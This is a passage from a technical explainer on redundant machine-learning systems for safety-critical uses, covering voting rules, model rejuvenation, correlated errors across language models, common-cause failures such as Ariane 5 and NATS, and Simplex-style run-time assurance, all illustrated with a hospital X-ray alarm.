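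The overlap that counts as agreement varies between studies. Nagao and Machida counted two boxes as the same object if their overlap was at least 0.5, while a 2024 driving study discussed below required more than 0.8. The hospital's two boxes, with an overlap of 0.67, would agree under the first limit but not the second. A strict limit produces false disagreements, while a loose one misses real differences, such as a hardware fault that moves a box only slightly. To catch such faults, designers can keep bit-for-bit comparison between identical copies and use semantic comparison between different models.

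When models output numbers such as steering angles, the system needs a rule for merging them as well as a tolerance. Wu, Rubaiyat and colleagues (2018), in *Model Fusion*, weighted and combined the angles from three neural networks. A plain average is risky. If two networks steer 2 and 3 degrees to the right and a faulty one steers 40 degrees to the left, the average is nearly 12 degrees to the left, while the median is 2 degrees to the right.

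### Ties, weights and skipped decisions

Two yes-or-no alarms tie whenever they disagree, and the "any one" and "both" rules are two ways to break the tie. The hospital could instead send every disagreement to a radiologist. With the independent error rates above, that would be about 400 images a year, 9 or 10 of them showing a collapsed lung.

When there are more than two possible answers, three models can all disagree. In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) broke such ties by taking the answer of AlexNet, the least accurate of their three networks. With this rule, majority voting was right on 97.88% of images, compared with 98.13% for the best single network.

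They also tried giving better networks more votes. The best one received a weight of 0.573, more than half the total, so the other two could never outvote it and the hospital would have paid for them without benefit. When they repeated the test on a new split of the images, the weighted vote had the same accuracy and the same numbers of serious and minor errors as that network alone.

Adding up the networks' probabilities for each sign, again with weights, worked better. It reached 98.40% and cut the most dangerous errors from 17 to 11, a difference of only six images in about 6,300. Because the method relies on these probabilities, a model that gives a wrong answer a high probability can still decide the result.

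A strong deliberate attack on the images brought every method down to about 61% or 62%, but the number of dangerous errors ranged from 48 under weighted probabilities to 338 under majority voting. Majority voting probably did so badly because the attack caused many ties. Gao and colleagues had chosen AlexNet, the weakest network, to settle ties, which were rare without the attack.

A voter can also decline to answer, which is safe only if the system can wait. Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, in *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems*, tested this in a driving simulator in 2024. When the detectors didn't agree, the car kept its current speed and steering. The researchers then corrupted some detectors by changing their internal weights at random:

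| Detectors | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| One, faulty | 27 of 30 |
| Two, one of them faulty | 13 of 20 |
| Three, one of them faulty | 0 of 20 |
| Three, two of them faulty | 12 of 20 |

The car started close behind another vehicle, so keeping its speed soon became dangerous. With two detectors, one faulty detector could block every decision, but the third restored a majority.

### Restoring models while they run

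Voting works only while most of the models are sound. Models can become faulty one after another, and the vote hides the first faults. *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (2025), by Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, adds a mechanism called rejuvenation, which restarts one model at a time from a safe copy, whether or not anyone has noticed a fault. If three models are running, two must agree. If only two are running, both must agree or the voter skips the decision. If only one is running, it decides alone.

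To estimate the benefit, the team trained three networks on German traffic signs and changed one weight in each to imitate a memory fault or an attack. Accuracy fell from between 92% and 96% to about 75% to 77%. They put these results into a mathematical model in which a network becomes faulty after about 25 minutes on average and the system restores one every 5 minutes. The table gives the estimated reliability, counting only wrong outputs as failures:

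| Arrangement | Without periodic restoration | With it |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Two networks | 94.4% | 96.7% |
| Three networks | 90.3% | 95.3% |

Two networks do better than three here because the voter may skip a decision when they disagree, and a skip doesn't count as a failure. Wen and colleagues warn that this result doesn't hold where skipping is unsafe, as it was for the car in their 2024 study. For the same reason, a faulty network can do more harm than one that has stopped completely. They calculated a reliability of 88.2% with two sound networks and a faulty third, compared with 97.7% if the third had stopped.

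In the driving simulator, Wen and colleagues tested three detectors on eight routes with five runs each. The cars collided in 33 of 40 runs without periodic restoration and in none with it. On one route they also varied the interval between restorations. Five runs at each interval produced no collisions at 3 seconds, one at 5, two at 7 and three at 9.

The tests were harsher than real driving in that detectors became faulty after 8 seconds on average, far sooner than expected on the road. They were also generous, because the mechanism had a two-in-three chance of prioritising a faulty detector for restart, and reloading cured every fault the team had injected. By the 3/n rule, forty runs without a collision support only the claim that the collision rate is below about 7.5% per run.

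Reloading a model can't fix a fault it learned in training, so a restored X-ray model would still rely on the drainage tube. Wen and colleagues suggest that the mechanism could load a different model at each restart, which would make repeated attacks harder. Changing models this way would also produce combinations that nobody had assessed, unless the baseline covered all of them.

### Delay, cost and the voter itself

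A voter that waits for every model is as slow as the slowest one. Suppose each of three models takes more than a minute on 1% of images, independently of the others. Waiting for all three would delay about 3% of images, but waiting for any two would delay only 0.03%. Under the "any one" rule, the alarm can sound as soon as one model raises it, but the system can't report that there is no problem until every model has answered. The voter therefore needs a deadline and a rule for models that miss it.

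That rule can unintentionally change the arrangement. If one of three models stops and the voter counts the missing answer as "no alarm", "two of three" becomes "both of two", and the miss rate in the worked example rises from 0.725% to 9.75%. If the voter counts the missing answer as an alarm, the remaining models work as "any one of two", with few misses but many more false alarms. For the hospital, counting it as an alarm is probably the better choice until someone repairs the model.

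Three models also need roughly three times the computing of one, and each must be maintained and reassessed. Altering the input of one model takes considerably fewer resources than building and running several, according to the Laboratory for System Dependability's *N-version Machine Learning System* page. Vehicles have little room for duplicate computers. *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems* describes a scheme that needs fewer resources, in which redundant driving programs receive sensor data from slightly different moments. Because the scene barely changes between those moments, the programs' outputs should stay close, and a large difference suggests a hardware fault.

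Every decision passes through the voter, so its failures add to those of the models. If the hospital's voter lost 1 alarm in 1,000, the miss rate under "two of three" would rise from 0.725% to about 0.82%, which is tolerable. But BMW's target for a half-blocked lane was 5 failures in 10 million encounters, and a voter that failed once in a million encounters would alone cause twice as many failures as the target allows.

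Wen and colleagues assume that the voter and the restoration mechanism never fail, because both are simple enough to build in hardware or place inside formally verified software. This assumption is reasonable for a circuit that counts three yes-or-no signals, but less convincing for a program that performs semantic comparison, which requires matching boxes, reversing image changes and applying tolerances. A designer can keep the voter simple by having each model first reduce its output to a few fixed categories. Engineers can also test the voter separately by feeding it invented disagreements, late answers and missing answers for which they know the correct response.

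### Agreement between written answers

Outputs are hardest to compare when models write sentences, because counting shared words can be misleading. This method would treat "small collapse of the left lung" and "minor left-sided pneumothorax" as different, since they share only one word, although they mean the same thing. It would also treat "collapse of the left lung" and "no collapse of the left lung" as nearly identical, although they mean the opposite.

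The safest solution is for each model to give its decision on a short form (collapse or no collapse, left or right) instead of in free text, and to write its explanation separately. The voter then compares the forms. *SafeLawBench* (2025) could use a plain majority vote because its questions had fixed answer options. Voting over repeated answers from the same language model improved average accuracy for 18 of 20 models. Models whose answers hardly varied gained almost nothing, as one would expect of near-identical copies.

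Program code and commands allow stricter checks. In *Tail-aware N-version Machine Learning Models for Reliable API Recommendation* (2026), several models propose sequences of calls to a software library. Before choosing among them, the system can discard any sequence containing a call that is missing from its records or that it has marked as rare. For whole programs, the voter can compare what the programs do instead of their text. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) compared programs this way on a million test inputs. Majority voting among three AI-written programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, even though the programs shared some failures.

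For agents that operate a computer, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) proposes asking the same question through different prompts, forms of input or models, and treating disagreement as a sign of a possible fault. If the answers are open-ended, the system also needs a way to judge whether they disagree. This will often be another language model, which makes errors of its own.

Suppose two models each write a wrong finding in 5% of cases, independently, and the system releases the first model's text whenever the judge classifies the two findings as matching. Both are wrong in 0.25% of cases, and exactly one is wrong in 9.5%. If the judge accepts 4% of the conflicting pairs as matching, the system will release the wrong text in half of those, or 0.19% of all cases. The share of cases in which a wrong finding gets through could then rise from 0.25% to 0.44%. If the judge also rejects 3%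 of the pairs in which both findings are right, another 2.7% of all cases go to a person unnecessarily.

The hospital can measure both error rates by testing the judge on pairs of findings that radiologists have already marked as equivalent or conflicting. Many of the pairs should differ only in a "no", a side of the body or a number, since a judge is most likely to miss these differences and doctors most need to know about them. A judge built on the same language model as one of the writers may also make the same mistakes as that writer, so its error rate could be higher when that writer is wrong than it is on ordinary pairs.

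## Measuring whether parallel systems fail together

If two models each miss 5% of collapsed lungs and their errors are independent, both will miss the same one 0.25% of the time. The assumption of independence has failed for rockets, air traffic control, hand-written programs and language models, so the hospital has to measure how often its models miss the same patient.

### Two backups that stopped with the main system

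On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight. Its two inertial reference systems, which measure orientation and movement, had identical hardware and software. One was active and the other was on standby. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains that each unit tried to convert a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit format with a maximum value of 32,767. Engineers had written the code for Ariane 4, and Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, so the number was too large. The specification required a unit to shut down after any such error. The standby unit shut down one data cycle, or 72 milliseconds, before the active one, so the flight computer had no working unit to switch to.

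The Inquiry Board traced the shutdown rule to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. If a chip breaks, it makes sense to stop the unit and use the other one. Here, the rule shut down two units with working hardware because of a calculation that served no purpose after lift-off.

Something similar happened to the UK's flight-plan system on 28 August 2023. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to the plan for a single flight from Los Angeles to Paris. While looking for the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace, the software matched the code DVL, which stands for both Deauville in France and Devil's Lake in North Dakota. As a result, the aircraft seemed to leave UK airspace before entering it. The primary system disconnected itself to keep bad data away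 from controllers. The secondary system took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too. This took about 20 seconds. Staff then had to enter plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of 800, and the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers and others.

The primary and backup systems had separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms, but ran the same software. NATS, which provides the UK's air traffic control, had processed over 15 million flight plans with it since 2018. By the 3/n rule, such a record supports a failure rate below 1 in 5 million plans, but it doesn't show whether the backup could process a plan that stopped the primary system.

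Both incidents were common-cause failures. NATS and its software supplier told the Civil Aviation Authority's panel that the secondary system was mainly meant to cover hardware and connection faults. The supplier agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have prevented the flight plan that stopped the primary system from reaching the secondary. The hospital could easily take the same precaution by sending any image that crashes one model straight to a radiologist instead of to an identical copy.

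### Why separately written programs fail on the same inputs

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had students at two universities write 27 versions from the same specification, without working together, and ran every version on a million random inputs. Most versions were very reliable on their own, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

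Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a mathematical explanation the year before. Some inputs are harder than others for anyone who writes the program. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written version fails on input x. The average of θ over all inputs is the failure rate p of a typical version. If two teams work independently, both their versions fail on input x with probability θ(x)². Their joint failure rate is the average of θ², which equals p² plus the variance of θ. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice even independent teams produce programs that fail together at a rate higher than p².

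Suppose 1 in 10 collapsed lungs is faint, and any newly trained model has a 1% chance of missing an ordinary one and a 41% chance of missing a faint one. The average miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%. Two independently built models both miss the collapsed lung in 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 1.69% of cases, almost seven times the 0.25% obtained by squaring the average miss rate.

The models miss the same patient less often if they have trouble with different patients. If model B has trouble with a different tenth of the patients and none with faint collapses, both models miss the same patient in only 0.09% of cases, which is less often than if their misses were independent. Keeping the development teams apart does not achieve this by itself, but a different sensor or different training data might, if it changes which cases are hard.

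Gujarati, Gopalakrishnan and Pattabiraman (2020), in *N-Version Programming for ML Components*, give shared failures on difficult inputs as one reason N-version programming fell out of favour. They argue that it is worth reconsidering for learned models, because extra versions take computing time instead of programmers' time. They calculate that dozens of versions would improve reliability substantially, but they assume a level of diversity among the versions. They left the question of whether real models are that diverse for later work.

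### The joint failure rate of two systems

For two systems, the joint failure rate β follows from their separate error rates and the correlation between their errors. Let E₁ equal 1 when model A misses a patient and 0 when it doesn't, and let E₂ do the same for model B. Their averages are the miss rates p₁ and p₂. The product E₁E₂ equals 1 only if both models miss, so its average is β. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here is β − p₁p₂. The error correlation ρ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and a yes-or-no quantity with rate p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). Rearranging gives:

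β = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

If each model has a 5% error rate and ρ = 0.36, β is 0.0025 + 0.36 × 0.0475 = 0.0196, or 1.96%. That is nearly eight times the 0.25% for independent errors and about twice the hospital's 1% limit. To stay within the limit, the hospital would need two such models with ρ no higher than about 0.16.

ρ can be misleading on its own. After model A's update, model B caught nothing that A missed, yet ρ was only 0.70. The two models missed 3 and 6 cases in 100, and ρ can reach 1 only when both error rates are equal. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses coverage, which is easier to interpret. Coverage is the share of the better model's errors that the other model avoids, or 1 − β/min(p₁, p₂). It was 80% for the hospital's original pair and zero after the update. If each model has a 5% error rate, coverage is 95%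 when their errors are independent and 61% when ρ is 0.36.

### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two language models choose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, which had 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice among three wrong options. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Random choice is a weak baseline, since people also find some wrong options more tempting than others.

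Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. A hospital that buys the two most accurate models on the market may therefore find that both make many of the same mistakes.

This measure is the proportion of shared errors that comparing the two models' answers would fail to reveal, which is different from β. If both models are wrong on 2% of questions and agree on 60% of those, they are both wrong without any warning on 1.2% of all questions, and the other 0.8% show up as disagreements. With a yes-or-no alarm, each case has only one wrong answer, so two models that both miss a patient always agree.

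Published correlations also depend on what the researchers count as an error. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions. Each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome, which was 0 or 1. Because the same outcome is subtracted from every model's forecast, errors on unpredictable events correlate whatever the models' faults. If two forecasters always answered 50%, their errors would have a correlation of 1. The 0.77 therefore shouldn't be used in the formula for β, which needs correlations between right-or-wrong results.

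### How many independent votes a panel is worth

A panel's correlation can also be expressed as an effective number of independent votes. If k votes each have variance v and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance v(1 + (k−1)ρ)/k. The average of n independent votes has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives n = k/(1 + (k−1)ρ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and their most common answer counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Because n approaches 1/ρ as the panel grows, no number of such models would be worth more than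 about 2.6 votes.

The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two similar collections, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. New wording and a higher sampling temperature hardly changed the effective number of votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered that number to 1.9, as did keeping only the best judge from each family.

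Even when all nine judges gave the same answer, as they did on 319 items, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. If the hospital skipped human review of unanimous answers, it would let these errors through.

Kohli estimates that people did better, with a human panel worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models across the three collections. But Kohli simulated the human panel by drawing ten labels for each item from the pooled answers, as if the annotators were interchangeable. In such a draw, errors can coincide only because an item is hard. Real colleagues who trained together may also share habits, so the hospital shouldn't assume that its radiologists would do as well.

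The effective number of votes describes how noisy the average vote is, but it cannot replace a count of joint failures. Kohli's judges were wrong on 32% of items on average. If they had behaved like 2.18 independent judges, all of them would have been wrong on 8.6% of items, but all of them were wrong on only 5.1%.

### Why three or more systems need a direct count

With three or more systems, pairwise correlations no longer determine β. Suppose each of three models misses 5 patients in 100, and every pair of models shares exactly 2 of its misses. The correlation is then 0.37 for every pair, but the misses can still fall in different ways:

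| Patients out of 100 | All pairs share the same 2 patients | Each pair shares a different 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by all three models | 2 | 0 |
| Missed by exactly two | 0 | 6 |
| Missed by only one | 9 | 3 |
| Missed under "any one of three" | 2 | 0 |
| Missed under "two of three" | 2 | 6 |

The hospital would prefer the right-hand column if any one model can sound the alarm, and the left-hand column if two must agree. Even if it measured the three correlations exactly, it couldn't use them to tell which column describes its own models.

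Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this for any three or more models and measures β directly for up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Many systems return one of their models' answers, whether they vote, choose a model for each question or pass hard questions to a stronger model. When every model is wrong, these systems are too, so their accuracy can't exceed 1 − β. A system that writes a new answer from several drafts could in principle do better.

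All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 questions from MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, which makes β 5.2%. The best model was right on 83.6%, so even a perfect method of choosing among the answers could add only 11.2 points, reaching 94.8%. Real methods may gain far less. On an easier mix of questions with 15 models, perfect choice would have added 4.4 points, but a program trained to pick the right model for each question added only about half a point, which could be chance.

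Chen also tried to predict β from the pairwise correlations. Three standard statistical models gave between 2.1% and 2.6%, about half the observed rate. The predictions were accurate for pairs of models but got worse as the number of models grew. One likely reason is that a shared cause makes every model fail on some questions. Suppose 2% of collapsed lungs are invisible to any model that reads front-view X-rays, and each model also misses about 3% of the rest independently. One model misses 5%, two miss 2.09% together, and three miss 2.003%. Adding more models can't reduce the shared 2%, but a different source of information, such as a side view or an ultrasound scan, could.

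The answer format matters at least as much as the number of models. Chen counted the questions that every model got wrong on four kinds of task:

| Task | Questions | All models wrong | β, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, open answers | 330 | 17 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1%) |
| Competitive programming | 63 | 5 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6%) |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 130 | 0 | 0% (up to about 3%) |
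| Graduate-level science, free answers | 79 | 10 | 12.7% (6.2–22.0%) |

The 79 science questions in the last row come from the same test as the multiple-choice ones. At least one model was right on each of the 79 when the models could choose from a list, but all of them failed on 10 when they had to write the answer themselves. Part of the difference is luck, because if 52 models each guessed at random among four options, the chance that all would be wrong on a given question is about 1 in 3 million. A β measured with multiple-choice questions is therefore weak evidence about a system that has to write its own findings.

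A yes-or-no alarm has the same weakness. A model that raised the alarm on half of all images at random would catch half of the patients that the other models miss, but it would also raise thousands of false alarms. The hospital should compare joint miss rates only between arrangements with similar false-alarm rates. The rate of yes answers made a large difference when Gorbett and colleagues asked pairs of models whether claims were true. The models tended to answer yes, and both accepted the same false claim 30.2% of the time. Stricter thresholds reduced the number of yes answers, and the figure fell to 13.3%.

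### When different models help

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model answered 90.5% correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 was correct on only 84.3%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Manrique and colleagues attribute the poor result to these shared errors, but the models' unequal quality must also have contributed. The models' accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, with an average of about 75%. The vote's accuracy was well above that average and higher than that of all but the four best of the 15 models. Someone who doesn't know which model is best might reasonably take a vote, but testing the models on a few hundred questions would have identified a better choice.

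Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and conclude that the models collectively know the answer. That figure doesn't support the conclusion, because fifteen models guessing independently among four options would produce at least one right answer on 98.7% of questions on average.

Chen found the same penalty for mixing good and weak models. Across all 455 trios from 15 models, a majority vote scored on average 10 points below the trio's best member on hard questions and 2 points below on easier ones.

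Using different models helped when they were about equally good. Chen compared groups of three models with similar accuracy against three answers sampled from the best model. Errors correlated at 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated answers from the same model. By Kohli's formula, three votes were therefore equivalent to 1.6 independent votes in the mixed groups and about 1.2 with the single model. The mixed groups scored 2.7 points higher on average, and they scored higher in all 60 random splits of the data. On MATH-500, where errors correlated at 0.59 between different models, the advantage fell to 2.0 points and could have been due to chance. Using different models of equal quality seems worthwhile, but the gain is modest.

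Choosing models from different developers is a common way to seek diversity, but it does not guarantee it. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models from five families. They read the models' answers and also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to judge from a model's internal activity whether a claim was true. With one kind of probe, the correlation between errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both models' probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but the share of false claims that both accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, partly because some models that were the only ones tested from their family were less accurate. This share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, a far larger difference than the one between same-family and cross-family pairs.

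The lower correlation might matter more for more accurate systems. These probes erred on roughly a fifth of claims, so their errors would often have coincided even if they were independent. If each system erred on 5% of claims, almost all of β would come from the correlation, and reducing ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut β from 1.96% to 1.49%, a useful improvement but still above the hospital's limit.

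### Finding some shared errors without known answers

Counting joint failures requires knowing the right answers, which nobody has for most decisions in daily use. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove, without those answers, that some shared errors exist. They ask each model separately about a claim and its opposite, for example whether 61 is less than 72 and whether it is more. Exactly one of the two claims is true, so a model that accepts both has made a mistake. If two models each accept both claims, they must have accepted the same false one.

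The share of pairs in which both models accept both claims is a lower bound on the rate of false agreement, meaning that both models accept the same false claim. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The contradictions show that the false-agreement rate is at least 6%, but the actual rate is 10%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model rejects the true claim. If both reject it, their answers are consistent but wrong, and can't be distinguished from correct answers without an answer key.

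The method therefore works worst on consistent models. On three datasets, after correcting for the tendency to say yes, between 8% and 37% of what two models jointly accepted was false, but contradictions alone proved only 2% to 11% false. The hospital could use the method on models that write findings by asking each one separately whether the left lung has collapsed and whether it has not. A high count of shared contradictions would be a reason to stop, but a low count wouldn't show that the models are safe.

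### How to measure joint failure on one's own cases

Because results vary so much with the task, the answer format and the particular pair, published correlations can't replace a local measurement. The hospital could proceed like this:

1. Fix the model versions, thresholds and prompts, and write down what counts as a failure, including late and missing answers.
2. Collect cases that none of the models trained on, in roughly the mix that the system will meet. With only 100 collapsed lungs a year, the hospital will need old images or help from other hospitals.
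3. Establish the right answers without using the models, for example from later scans. An AI judge is a poor substitute, since Kim and colleagues found that such judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company.
4. Run every model on every case without showing it the others' answers, and save each output separately.
5. For each case, count how many models failed. Do this separately for patients with a collapsed lung and for healthy ones, and then apply the actual voting rule.
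6. Calculate an interval for β, and compare the whole arrangement with its best single member on the same cases.
7. Read every case on which all the models failed, and look for a shared cause.
8. Feed in damaged files, missing fields and extreme values, and check whether one input can stop every model. An archive of ordinary images won't contain the kind of input that stopped both of Ariane's units.

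Suppose the hospital gathers 1,000 patients with a collapsed lung and gets these results:

| | Model B finds it | Model B misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Model A finds it | 904 | 46 |
| Model A misses it | 36 | 14 |

Model A misses 50 patients and model B misses 60. If their errors were independent, both would miss about 3 of the same patients, but they both miss 14. That makes β 1.4%, ρ about 0.21 and coverage 72%. The 95% interval for β runs from about 0.8% to 2.3%, using the Clopper–Pearson method, which Chen also uses and most statistics software includes. To claim with 95% confidence that β is below 1%, the hospital would need to see no more than 4 joint misses in 1,000 patients. Its original figure of 1 in 100 was far weaker evidence than it seemed, because it is compatible with a rate as high as 4.7%.

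The 14 patients may also have something in common. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 had no drainage tube, and 11 of the 14 joint misses were among them. The joint failure rate is then 5.5% for patients without a tube and 0.4% for the rest. Doctors already know about the patients with tubes, so the alarm matters most for those without, and they are the ones it misses most often. A third model trained on untreated patients would probably help more than one with a better overall score.

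Some joint failures will turn out to be faults in the test. In the Colombian study, all the models missed the same 5 questions. Manrique and colleagues judged one of these ambiguous, and another was about a document that the models had not received. Reviewers should correct such cases, but also check a sample of the other cases with equal care. If they look for labelling mistakes only where the models failed, the corrections can only make the system look better.

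Once the alarm is in use, the log of disagreements will include collapsed lungs that one model catches and the other misses, but not those that both miss. Reviewing random images that neither model flagged would be slow, since only one or two in 10,000 would show a missed collapse. It is quicker to start with patients in whom a radiologist later found a collapsed lung and look up the score each model gave the original image.

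## Adding a simpler checker and a safe fallback

The hospital's two models missed the same 14 of 1,000 patients with a collapsed lung, and a third learned model might miss many of those 14 too. Another option is to protect against the main model's errors with a component simple enough that engineers can prove how it behaves. This component can be worse at the job than the model, as long as it is safe and takes over in time.

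### The Simplex design

The computer scientist Lui Sha described this arrangement, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software while the software was running.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a program that sorts lists. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove it for a fast, complicated one. They let the fast program rearrange the list through a small verified module, which stops it from adding, deleting or altering any item. The module then checks in one pass that the items are in order. If they aren't, or if the fast program runs out of time, the slow program sorts the list, so the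 final list is correct whatever the fast program does.

A steering command is harder to check, because often nobody can say whether a single command is right. Sha's solution is to check where the command would lead:

1. The capable but unproven controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor works out what state the system would be in after carrying it out.
3. If the simple, proven controller could still recover from that state, the command goes ahead, even if it is a poor one.
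4. If not, the switch blocks the command and the simple controller takes over.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the simple controller doesn't need to do everything the main one does. A self-driving car's fallback might only keep the car in its lane and brake. But the fewer situations the fallback can recover from, the more often the monitor must interrupt the main controller. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) reduce these interruptions by switching between several simple controllers to suit the circumstances. Their design remained safe when they injected faults and when the main controller was a neural network trained to imitate demonstrations.

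Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real-world example. It has a sophisticated main controller and a secondary one based on control laws from the 747, which had been in use for over 25 years by then. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

The guarantee holds only if faults in the complex part do not corrupt the simple part or the switch, the simple part runs on time, and it works correctly despite the faults that the designers planned for.

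### Run-time assurance in aviation

In aviation, this approach is called run-time assurance. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), written mainly for unmanned aircraft, describes how to build it. The standard's term for the unproven part is the "complex function". Designers surround it with an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions, all developed to the level of assurance that a safety assessment requires.

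The standard separates the limit that the system must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts. The gap must allow for every delay, including the time to detect the problem, start the recovery function and complete the recovery. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and can slow by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 40 metres to stop. If detection and switching take half a second, the car covers another 10 metres, so the monitor must act at least 50 metres before an obstacle. If a wet road halves the car's braking rate, this minimum distance rises to 90 metres. The standard therefore allows thresholds that change with conditions, and advises adding a safety margin because they may be imprecise.

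It also tells designers to set an acceptable false-alarm rate and to prevent "chattering", or rapid switching back and forth, for example by returning control only when the car is well clear of the threshold.

The system is protected only where the monitor can detect a problem and a recovery function can deal with it. If the hospital's monitor works all night but the fallback radiologist leaves at 8 p.m., the arrangement covers only the hours before 8. ASTM requires designers to calculate this coverage and use the system only within it.

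The standard's worked example is a ground-collision avoidance system like those the US Air Force has fielded on F-16 fighters. The complex function is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. The system leaves the pilot in control until a crash is imminent, then has an autopilot steer away from the ground, and returns control when the aircraft's path is clear of nearby terrain. Because the system intervenes so late, pilots can fly low on purpose, which an overcautious monitor would prevent.

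Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applied the standard's first edition to learned components. It argued that a learned component might still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture would keep this from affecting safety. This is true only for the unexpected behavior that the architecture covers.

The 2021 edition is also meant to let developers upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. This is an advantage for learned models because a proof about the monitor and fallback doesn't depend on the model's internals. But changing the model can change how often the fallback runs. If a new version crosses the threshold three times as often, the fallback runs three times as often, possibly without anyone having planned for it.

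European aviation rules for AI are still being developed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)'s *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. In November 2025 the agency opened a three-month consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and planned a second proposal for 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). By September 2026 it was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). *CoDANN II*, EASA's earlier study with the company Daedalean, examined runtime monitoring and the detection of unfamiliar inputs for a neural network that looks for other aircraft.

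### What a monitor can check

The sorting program has an ideal monitor, because checking that a list is in order is easy and catches every mistake. Most AI decisions have no such test, so designers combine partial ones. For the X-ray alarm, these might be:

| Check | Example | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | The exposure value is impossible | Values that are possible but wrong |
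| Unfamiliar input | A child's X-ray, when the training images showed adults | Errors on ordinary-looking images |
| Low confidence | The model's score is between 0.4 and 0.6 | Confident errors |
| Broken rule | The finding names the left lung but the box marks the right | Wrong findings that are consistent |
| Conflict with another measurement | The patient's oxygen level is falling but the alarm is silent | Patients whose oxygen level is still normal |

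Limits and rules are the easiest checks to verify. ASTM gives the example of a compass reading stored as a 32-bit number, which can hold values far above 360 degrees. A few lines of code can reject those values.

Confidence is a much weaker signal. Pitale, Abbaspour and Upadhyay (2024), in *Inherent Diverse Redundant Safety Mechanisms for AI-based Software Elements in Automotive Applications*, warn that overconfident models "fail silently", without alerting the rest of the system. Classifiers usually turn their raw scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax, which can produce a high probability even for an image unlike anything in the training data. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the raw scores by a constant before applying softmax. With a constant of 2, a yes-or-no model's 99% becomes about 91%. This lowers the probability but leaves the images in the same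 order from most to least doubtful, so a wrong answer that ranked among the most confident still does. Pitale and colleagues conclude that neither softmax nor temperature scaling can serve by itself as a redundant safety mechanism.

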